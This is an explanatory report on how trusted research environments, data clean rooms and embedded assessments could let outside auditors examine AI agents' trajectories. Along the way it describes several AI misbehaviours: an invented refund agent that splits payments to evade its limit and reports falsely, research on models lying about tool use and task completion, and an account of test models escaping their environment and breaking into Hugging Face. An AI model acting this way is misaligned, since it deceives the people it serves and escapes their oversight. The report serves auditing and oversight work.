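# Trusted research environments and data clean rooms for auditing AI agent records

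## What do AI agents' records contain, and why not simply hand them to auditors?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment system. The software around the model usually keeps an ordered record of each run, called a trajectory, which contains the agent's starting instructions, its written reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and how the run ended. An agent's records consist of its trajectories and the monitoring flags, permissions and system logs that a company keeps about them. In this report, an auditor is a person or body that checks claims about an agent's behaviour and does not work for the company under examination.

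Such records matter more for agents than for ordinary chatbots because agents act. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by their direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. They list auditability among ten principles for managing agents, and they want independent third parties to have secure access when evaluating AI systems. Providing that access is difficult because a trajectory contains much besides the agent's conduct.

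### One refund, line by line

Suppose an online shop for baby equipment uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The shop rents the underlying model from an AI developer. The agent may refund up to €100 per order but must ask a manager before refunding more. An auditor wants to know how often the agent exceeded its limit last quarter, and whether it reported this truthfully when it did. The table shows one invented run.

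| Part of the trajectory | Content in this run | What makes it sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives first) | Rules on safety, tone and the format of tool calls | Rivals could copy it; attackers could search it for gaps |
| Shop's instructions | Refund at most €100 per order without a manager; accept damage claims under €30 without a photo | The second rule would be useful to fraudsters |
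| Customer's message | Dana Whitlow writes that a €140 twin pram came with a cracked wheel, a week after she brought her newborns home from hospital. She lives above the bakery in a small village | Name, home, family and health |
| Reasoning text | The limit is €100 per order, but the payment system checks each payment separately, so €90 and €50 would both go through | The developer guards this text, since competitors could train models on it |
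| Call to the order database | A search for the order, with the shop's password inside the command | A working password |
| Result of the search | Two years of Whitlow's purchases and the last digits of her card | Personal and payment data |
| Attached document | A courier's damage report naming the driver and a neighbour who signed for the parcel | Neither person ever dealt with the agent |
| Calls to the payment system | €90, then €50, for the same order | Payment data, and the breach itself |
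| Closing report to the shop | Refund issued within limit | A false statement that could embarrass both companies |

The agent appears compliant in the shop's payment ledger, because both payments are under €100. To see the breach, the auditor has to connect the two payments to one order and needs the shop's confidential instructions to know that the limit applies per order. Judging whether the agent was truthful takes still more of the record. Its closing report is false, but an agent that misread the rule would write the same report as one that worked around it, and the reasoning text is the only record that might show which happened.

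So the auditor cannot answer the questions from a version with the sensitive parts removed. Permission is also awkward, because the records contain other people's information as well as the data holder's. The data holder is the organisation that possesses the records, usually the model developer or the business that deploys the agent. It can waive its own confidentiality, but it has no obvious standing to waive the customer's or the courier driver's.

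### Why removing names is not enough

The usual first remedy is de-identification, which means removing or replacing names and other identifiers. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that a reader will recognise someone. A programmer can delete the risky columns from a spreadsheet, but in free text the identifying details are mixed in with everything else. Without Whitlow's name and card digits, the record still describes a woman with week-old twins who lives above a village bakery and bought a particular pram on a particular day, which is enough for any neighbour to name her. A filter that looks for names and telephone numbers would miss these details because they are the ordinary content of a complaint. A stricter filter that removed them would also start to remove the reason for the refund.

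This problem predates AI agents. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries after replacing account names with numbers, and reporters at The New York Times used the queries listed under one number to identify a woman in Georgia.

Filters have improved since then, though the developers who run them do not describe them as perfect. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (September 2026) relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into a programme in which outside workers grade de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through, especially in shorter sessions. It gave no rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether one chat in ten leaks something or one in ten thousand. The workers reportedly also receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about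 the user, including past prompts, hobbies, background and possibly location. Each of these details may be harmless alone, but combining them makes the user much easier to identify.

Users may object even where the filter works. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action over outside review that same month, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about how private their conversations were. The claim is unproven, but a developer considering sending its records to an auditor will know about it.

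### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers joined later. They asked OpenAI to hand over ChatGPT's logs so they could see how the chatbot used their work. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times at one point demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, which excluded business accounts and companies that reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface (its API). OpenAI offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and hand over only those, along with summary data on how people used ChatGPT, but the publishers refused.

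On 7 November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In her view, OpenAI had failed to explain why two protections were inadequate: the case's protective order, which governs what the parties may do with evidence, and the de-identification of every chat, on which OpenAI had by then spent two and a half months. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic, another AI developer, to produce five million records to music publishers.

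OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined. According to National Law Review's summary, she reasoned that even chats with none of the publishers' content could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, so a complete analysis needed them too. Auditors of the refund agent likewise need the thousands of unremarkable refunds, because they can't calculate how often a problem occurs without counting the cases where it didn't. She also considered the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million a safeguard in itself. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

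OpenAI's best argument, in a letter to the court quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was that courts do not let people who sue Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is fair for what users wrote, but it works less well for the text OpenAI's product generated, because the content of that text was in dispute. In an agent's trajectory, the product generates an even larger share of the text. Techdirt's opinion piece *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the users or even told them, a problem that better filtering would not solve.

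OpenAI complied with the order, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes tight access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case. The company had said earlier that only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read the chats. But on 15 January 2026 the magistrate judge called the extent of the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and redact less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, from the period before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, and put off a decision on penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s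 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July, the publishers sought sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of obstructing the release of datasets and logs, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds the allegations that the company deleted conversation logs and, for two years, concealed tools for searching them. A Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, includes the allegation that OpenAI had collected about 78 million de-identified chats for internal use before the Times sued. If that is right, some of the argument about the burden of preparing 20 million chats was about a kind of work the company had already done. These are one side's claims, and the court does not appear to have ruled on them. On 2 November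 2026, the publishers were still waiting for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The court did get the records out, which should give auditors some encouragement, but it took most of a year and the authority of a federal judge, which auditors mostly lack. De-identification also failed by removing too much, though people usually worry that it will remove too little. The same filter that leaves Whitlow's bakery in the text can, at stricter settings, make the text useless. OpenAI did the redacting itself, and the publishers had no originals to compare with the result. These records were chats, and agent trajectories presumably contain far more passwords, account histories and other people's documents, so the same exercise would be harder with them.

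### What auditors lose without real records

Given all this trouble, an auditor might prefer to test the agent on public or artificial data instead of the real records. OpenAI's researchers have measured what an auditor would lose by doing so, at least for chat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. The researchers take de-identified conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. A third model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

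The researchers then repeated the exercise with WildChat, a publicly downloadable collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. For each of three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), they regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic had an average multiplicative error of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, a statistically significant difference.

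A multiplicative error is the larger of two ratios. If *p* is the predicted rate and *r* the rate that later occurs, the error is

max(*p*/*r*, *r*/*p*)

so that a perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing double or half the true rate both score 2. Say a refund agent really breaks its limit in 10 runs out of 100,000. An error of 1.75 means an estimate of 17.5 or of 5.7. An error of 2.44 means 24.4 or 4.1. Both figures are averages, and single forecasts can miss by much more. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a web search, turned up in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000. The forecast from OpenAI's private data had been 1.7, too low by a factor of 21.

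On these numbers, an outsider with public chats is not so badly off. Testing with WildChat also identified the better behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The results for agents are much worse. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports the WildChat test on five models, with separate results for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, including misrepresenting whether a job is complete and lying about tools. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. A few very large errors could inflate that raw ratio, and the true rates still came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is a small part of the traffic. But the public substitute did worst on the group of categories that includes false reports about finished work, which are very close to the auditor's second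 question about the refund agent.

Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning text from the grader, since most outside evaluators wouldn't see it. The average error over all the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model sounds more confident than its reasoning justifies. An auditor could probably count refunds over the limit without the reasoning, but would probably need it to tell whether the agent understood that it was over the limit.

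Artificial records have a different problem, which is that making them convincing can require the confidential records they would replace. Williams and colleagues tried to simulate the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starting from roughly 120,000 trajectories of the company's own employees. A single trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm under study. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had more to work with, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator had been given the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time,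 a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, none of which an outside auditor has.

The comparison is limited evidence because OpenAI ran it on its own models with its own graders, and nobody outside the company can inspect the private half of the data. The main sample of 1.3 million conversations also excluded API traffic, business accounts, Codex and any chat with an attached file. A shop's refund agent would run on that kind of traffic, so the 1.75 figure doesn't show how well a developer could forecast the agent's behaviour. The more basic problem is that a forecast only estimates what a model tends to do. An auditor who wants to know what this agent did last quarter can count its actions in the real trajectories.

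Counting rare events takes many records, though. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that an event that happens in 3 out of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. An auditor would learn almost nothing about a breach that rare from a few dozen trajectories picked by the shop. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its own method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages, even with all that data.

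### Keeping the records and reading them in place

Auditors can only examine records that the company has kept. The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, but probably not those that handle shop refunds. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and both their providers and the businesses that deploy them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

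Other fields already have two arrangements for reading records that are too revealing to send. A trusted research environment is a controlled computing setting where approved people can analyse confidential data but cannot take it out. A data clean room is a commercial cloud service where two or more parties run permitted queries on combined data without receiving each other's rows.

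## How do statistics offices and health services let outsiders analyse confidential records?

Researchers want to use records about people and businesses that statistics offices have promised to keep confidential. In early 2003 the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse such records under controlled conditions. The economist Felix Ritchie and colleagues supplied an accompanying framework for deciding who could do what with the data. Its four parts covered projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 ONS had added a fifth part, about the data, so that it could describe its openly published files in the same terms, as Green and Ritchie (2023) recount in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. A researcher in New Zealand came up with the name "Five Safes" a few years later.

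British government bodies and universities run general-purpose secure data centres for health and social research, and these centres now all describe themselves in terms of the Five Safes framework. Statistics offices in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway do the same. South Australia wrote the framework's five parts into law in 2016, and the research rules in the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 follow them closely. Anyone planning to open AI agents' records to auditors would probably start from the same framework.

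### Five questions and one joint decision

An organisation using the Five Safes asks a question about each part, then makes one overall decision. The table simplifies the questions in Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’* (2017). Its other columns follow Green and Ritchie's comparison of three ways to release the same dataset, and show how much control the organisation has in each.

| Part | Question | Open file | Licensed download | Secure facility |
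|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | None | Some (online application) | High (staff review each application) |
| People | Will the users handle the data properly? | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
| Settings | Does the place of access prevent unauthorised use? | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated computers) |
| Data | Could a user recognise someone in the data? | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (little geographical detail, for example) | Minimal (de-identification only) |
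| Outputs | Could the results reveal someone's information? | None | None | High (staff review every output) |

Anyone can download an open file, or public-use file, and use it for any purpose on any computer, so all the protection has to be in the data. The US Census Bureau, for example, publishes only small samples of the individual answers to its American Community Survey (Bailie and Gong, 2025, *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*). In a secure facility, staff vet the project, train the researchers, isolate the computers and read everything that leaves. Because of these controls, the researchers can work with records that have had little more than names and other direct identifiers removed.

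The five questions are therefore judged together, since a tighter setting can make up for more detailed data. The word "safe" is slightly unfortunate because no single answer has to be safe in the ordinary sense. Ritchie compares this to eating out, where a Michelin-starred restaurant and a greasy spoon differ in price, quality and speed, but either can provide a good meal.

Ritchie advises organisations to take the questions one at a time at first. Otherwise, in Ritchie's experience, each profession steers the discussion towards its own subject. Statisticians want to talk about data protection and IT staff about the computers. A committee considering whether a project is worthwhile should assume that colleagues can provide suitable people and a suitable setting, though it will be tempted to reply that the answer depends on who sees the data and where. It should decide about the purpose on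 that basis and test the assumption later, when everyone considers the five answers together.

The framework doesn't officially rank its five controls, but Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, argue for settling the project first. In a long public consultation on data sharing in Australia, most concerns were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and how to stop data approved for one use from being used for another. On this view, the organisation decides how detailed the data should be last, once it knows who needs them and how they will see them. That order wouldn't work for the refund agent's trajectories, because removing detail from them also removes evidence. Green and Ritchie allow for such cases, where the level of detail is fixed in advance and the other four controls have to adjust to it.

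### One project from application to release

For *A Review of Trusted Research Environments to Support Next Generation Capabilities* (2021), Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues interviewed the operators of 20 trusted research environments, 15 of them in the UK, to learn how they work day to day. Practice varies, but a typical project runs roughly as follows. Suppose a university team wants to know whether people with asthma were more likely to end up in hospital with COVID-19.

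The team first applies for access, stating its question and methods, the datasets it needs and the benefit to the public. The data holder, often with an ethics committee, decides whether the use is lawful and worthwhile, and normally limits the data to what the question requires. Each named researcher takes a course in handling confidential data and signs an agreement. Some operators also hold the researcher's employer and line manager accountable for deliberate misuse.

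The operator's staff then prepare an extract. They replace each patient's number with a code, often one unique to the project, so that nobody can easily join the extract to another project's data. They also make some details less precise, for example by cutting a date of birth down to the month or year.

The researchers log in to a remote desktop, which shows them the extract and statistical software running on a server elsewhere, so they never receive a file. The remote machine has no internet access, and the operator disables printing, external drives and copying data out. Some operators also try to block pasting, though a user can get round this with a single command.

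On the remote desktop, researchers can look at individual rows, combine their tables and fit statistical models. To publish a result, they ask the operator to release the file containing it. One or more staff members check the file for anything that could identify a patient. They usually release only aggregate results, such as counts and averages, and the individual rows stay inside the environment. Checking takes staff time, so some operators limit the number of releases or charge heavy users more. One permits only two releases for a student project.

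Operators supervise researchers' sessions to very different degrees. One of the 20 operators records sessions and can monitor keystrokes. Another uses software that detects screenshot tools, and two keep a full log from login to logout. But one concern raised in the interviews was that gaps in the audit trail made it impossible to see what researchers had done, even when they had strayed from the approved question.

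### Analysing records without seeing them

In the project above, every member of the team could read patients' records. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing the GP records of more than 58 million people in England, does not allow this. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes the procedure, which at the time of writing was open only to COVID-19-related work.

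The asthma team would start without any patient data. It would choose from a list of curated variables, write its whole analysis as code, and test the code on dummy data that the platform generates. Once NHS England had approved the project, the team would submit the code to run on the real records, which stay on the secure servers of the companies that supply GPs' record systems. The code first produces a patient-level extract, which only a few OpenSAFELY staff can open, and then the results. The team sees only the aggregated results, on a remote desktop, and two people independently check anything it wants to release.

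OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of all analysis code run against patient-level data, and the code becomes public within a year. Outsiders can therefore see which analyses researchers ran, presumably including those whose results were never published. Operators of ordinary environments could keep a similar log, but would find it harder to record what someone learned by scrolling through rows.

The US Census Bureau has used a related method for a survey of household incomes linked to tax records. Bailie and Gong explain that researchers developed their analysis on synthetic records, which imitate the patterns in the confidential ones, and the bureau then ran their code on the originals. Synthetic records have to be realistic enough for designing an analysis, whereas OpenSAFELY's dummy data only need to reveal errors in the code.

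The Bennett Institute considers its technical controls an improvement on the industry standard. It is describing its own work, but the claim is plausible, because researchers can't photograph records that never appear on their screens. However, researchers can only ask about variables that someone has already defined, so they can't notice something unexpected by reading the records. That matters little for a study of asthma but could matter a lot in an investigation of misconduct, where the investigator often doesn't know beforehand what to look for.

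### The argument over measuring safety

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, reject the Five Safes almost entirely, mainly because the framework contains no objective standard of safety. A statistics office could make its users perfectly safe by admitting nobody and its data perfectly safe by deleting them, but the framework does not define any level of safety short of that. An organisation can therefore hold data with no real protection against re-identification and still declare them safe. The critics prefer methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to results so that including or leaving out any one person changes the results very little. They also object that organisations assess the risk only once, at the start, although people's motives change and new outside data can make old records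 easier to identify.

The critics also reject the idea that one control can make up for another. Supporters had compared the Five Safes to a graphic equaliser, on which a sound engineer raises one slider to balance another. Culnane and colleagues think the Five Safes are more like a house of cards, because if the organisation misjudges its people, the setting and project controls can fail too. A remote desktop protects data only from users who respect its limits, since a determined user could capture the screen automatically and extract the data from the images. Similarly, a project description is reliable only if the person who writes it is honest.

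Green and Ritchie call the first complaint a straw man, because the framework's designers never meant "safe" as an absolute standard. They see the lack of a number as a strength, for several reasons. A project's value and a researcher's training can't be measured in the same unit. Even the best-developed measure, the chance that someone could identify a person in a dataset, depends on guesses about the attacker's motives, resources and other information, so a figure with many decimal places is less objective than it looks. Some risks can't be modelled at all, such as the likelihood that an authorised user will sell sensitive information.

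On the way the controls depend on each other, they largely agree with the critics, and they use the point as another argument against measurement. If people and settings worked independently, an organisation could write

safe use = *f*(people, setting)

and trade one against the other. In their view the relationship is closer to

safe use = *f*(people | setting, setting | people)

where the vertical bar means "given". How likely a researcher is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on the researcher's training. Nobody knows the values to put in, or the form of *f*.

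This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single safety score, but a weaker defence of the equaliser analogy. If a setting's strength depends on the people in it, an organisation can't rely on a strong setting to make up for people it knows little about.

However, differential privacy, the critics' own remedy, is incomplete. Bailie and Gong agree that the framework lacks yardsticks, but they point out that differential privacy deals only with certain aspects of the data and the outputs. An office can't use it to judge whether a project is worthwhile or whether a researcher will lend a password to a colleague.

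Common minimum requirements would meet part of the criticism without a score. Sood, Li and colleagues (2024) worked with around 60 organisations and concluded in *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* that British environments had developed separately, differed widely and needed a baseline specification. A baseline could at least require someone to check what leaves the environment. In 2026 it emerged that one of the world's best-known health databases had no such check.

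### What has gone wrong

None of the 20 operators interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues reported a data breach serious enough to notify the authorities. One described a near miss in which a column that normally held hospital names contained private addresses in some rows. Researchers saw the addresses before staff withdrew the data and supplied a corrected version, but the addresses never left the environment.

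This record is reassuring, but it comes from operators who agreed to talk about themselves, and an operator with a recent breach had little reason to volunteer. The final version of the study, *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), reports that 22 of the 73 operators the researchers contacted took part, all under a non-disclosure agreement.

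The best-documented failure is at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data from about 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed to say that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. UK Biobank then found two more listings. Hallam (2026) reported in *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China* that one of the three offered data on 500,000 people. Alibaba removed all three listings with help from the British and Chinese governments.

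The charity's oversight committee traced the listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals, and UK Biobank (2026) published its findings in June. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee used a registered researcher's account. A third investigation involved two other hospitals. The committee believes that in all three cases people altered tables of participants' data and exported them from the charity's online research platform. The data were de-identified, and the committee believes nobody bought them.

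UK Biobank had only recently moved its researchers onto that platform. From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified data to their own computers if they promised to delete the data afterwards. It introduced the platform in 2020 for genome sequences, and made it the default for nearly everything in mid-2024. Policy and technical controls restricted downloads of participants' data, but researchers could export their results, and nobody checked that the exported files contained only results. In terms of the table above, the platform combined the detailed data of a secure facility with the output controls of a licensed download.

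Critics and defenders of the Five Safes could both cite this case. Critics had warned that a failure of "safe people" would also defeat "safe settings", and this happened when logins were borrowed. Defenders could answer that working through the five questions would have shown that the last, on safe outputs, had no answer. UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until output checks were in place, but it kept the platform open for its other data. The framework helps an organisation notice such a weakness, but it doesn't set a threshold at which the organisation must stop giving access.

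UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions involved, wrote to every participant and closed the platform to all researchers, including those who had done nothing wrong. The committee made nine recommendations, among them a dedicated security team, an output check, and a programme to have old downloads deleted and to audit the results. It also admitted that UK Biobank had taken too long to contact participants. On 22 October the chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote that an independent security company had cleared the platform, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). In mid-November, about half a year after the closure, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national health data authorities to readmit researchers in stages.

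Some of the committee's conclusions deserve caution. Its chair leads UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, other members sit on the biobank's advisory bodies, and the account of the borrowed logins comes partly from the hospitals' own lead researchers. The committee acknowledges that it had little opportunity for independent verification. It also says a repeat should be impossible once output checks exist. That seems optimistic, because operators told Kavianpour and colleagues that manual checks can miss deliberately hidden data and that screen capture avoids the checks altogether.

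Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more broadly from the case that vetting people before they get access is not enough, that oversight has to continue while they work, and that some institution has to be accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. This resembles the critics' complaint about one-off assessments. It would apply to auditors too, because they could lend their logins as easily as researchers can.

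### What is different about agent records

Much of this would also work for agent records. An auditor could apply, take the training, log in to an isolated desktop and ask for results to be released, as the asthma team did. But these environments developed around tables of coded information and statistical results, and agent records are not much like either.

Free text is the most obvious difficulty. UK Biobank withholds the free-text fields of clinical notes from researchers, and even details such as a rare occupation, because they could identify someone indirectly. UK LLC, which links data from long-running population studies, excludes free text altogether. If a developer applied that rule to the refund agent's records, an auditor could still find the split refund but couldn't judge whether the agent had been truthful about it.

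Operators could choose a different rule. Kavianpour and colleagues note that some environments already let researchers use language-processing software on unstructured text, though they found the established procedures strongest for classical statistics. The near miss with the hospital names, in which private addresses had slipped into a column meant for something else, also suggests how hard the preparation would be. In a trajectory, almost any field can contain an address, and some contain working passwords, which would be dangerous to give even to a well-trained auditor.

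OpenSAFELY's method would suit some of an auditor's questions. Code could count the orders on which refunds added up to more than €100, and the auditor would need to see only that count. Dummy trajectories for testing the code would need little more than the right format, so they would be far easier to make than the convincing simulations that Williams and colleagues built from real trajectories. The method is less suited to the question of whether the agent was truthful, because a person or model has to read what the agent wrote and compare it with what happened.

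An audit may also differ from research in its purpose. Bailie and Gong call a flow of information statistical if the sender intends it to describe a population rather than the particular people or organisations the data came from, and they note that the Five Safes assumes such a purpose. The asthma study clearly has a statistical purpose, and so does an estimate of how often refund agents break their limits. But an auditor may also need to establish that one agent made a false report on one day, and to name the company responsible. Green and Ritchie limit their discussion to research because operational uses, such as AI modelling, raise different problems.

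The data holder's position would change most. Bailie and Gong point out that the Five Safes is a self-assessment, in which the organisation that holds the data decides whether its own arrangements are good enough. A health service has little to lose from a study of asthma, so it can usually judge the application and check the results without much conflict of interest. An AI developer or an online shop would have to decide whether an inquiry into its own product was appropriate, who could conduct it and which findings to release. None of the five questions covers who should make those decisions, because the framework assumes that the data holder will.

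## What access have AI companies given outside evaluators so far?

So far, AI developers have decided for themselves what access to give outside evaluators. Each company negotiates separate terms with each evaluator about what the evaluator may study, which staff may do it and what they can publish. These arrangements came to look more like trusted research environments during 2026, as evaluators who used to test models over the internet started working in the companies' offices. None of the companies uses that term for its arrangement.

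### From remote testing to a desk in the office

Evaluators usually get remote access to a model. In June, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let METR query two versions of the model through its API and read the raw reasoning text, and had answered some written questions. METR could generate new trajectories, but the materials OpenAI provided did not include records of its agents' earlier work. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

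Companies gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each participant shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new models. OpenAI updated some of its answers for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. However, METR seems to have relied largely on what the companies told it about internal use.

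*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The paper calls this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems, meaning that an outside evaluator worked inside the company with agreed access to those systems. METR found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so remote testing would probably have missed it.

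The second embedded assessment was closer to an audit of the refund agent, because the evaluators investigated something agents had already done. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what had happened.

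According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the datasets they were reading, and they requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much to read in the time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An auditor of the refund agent could face all of these problems, even with a cooperative company.

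### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI announced its first group of evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

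The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions of the work and on announcements by two of the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length. The announcements are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

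| Assessor | Time and staff | Purpose | What OpenAI opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage: selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
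| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers | The internals of models, for analysis on Goodfire's platform |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in one large training run; later, test its monitors | For the first assessment: checkpoints, trajectories from training and evaluation, and monitoring records for that run |
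| Transluce | Several staff for six weeks from early December | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents |

METR's terms are the most useful precedent for reading agent records. OpenAI chose the training run, its largest yet to use reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks). But METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches as it learns more, subject to the agreed access and safety arrangements. An auditor who could search the refund agent's trajectories this way wouldn't have to rely on a few dozen examples picked by the shop.

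Goodfire's work is harder to count as an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Outsiders therefore have less reason to treat the results as a check on OpenAI.

### OpenAI's terms and the Five Safes

The table compares OpenAI's arrangement with a secure research facility on each of the Five Safes. Most of the right-hand column comes from Transluce's agreement, because Transluce has published the most detailed terms. The other assessors' terms may differ.

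| Part | Secure research facility | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | The data holder reviews each application | Each assessor has an agreed scope, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| People | Researchers take a course and sign an agreement | OpenAI reviews and approves the staff |
| Settings | An isolated desktop, usually remote | OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, on its premises |
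| Data | An extract with direct identifiers removed | Selected models, evaluations, transcripts and documents |
| Outputs | The operator's staff check that results do not reveal anyone's information | OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions |

The two columns match quite well, but the controls have different purposes. A health service checks results to protect its patients, who have no part in the research. OpenAI checks a report about its own models, mainly to protect its intellectual property and other non-public information. Charnock and colleagues make the comparison with trusted research environments, suggesting that developers could limit the risk to their trade secrets by monitoring evaluators' activity and screening material before it leaves, as those environments do.

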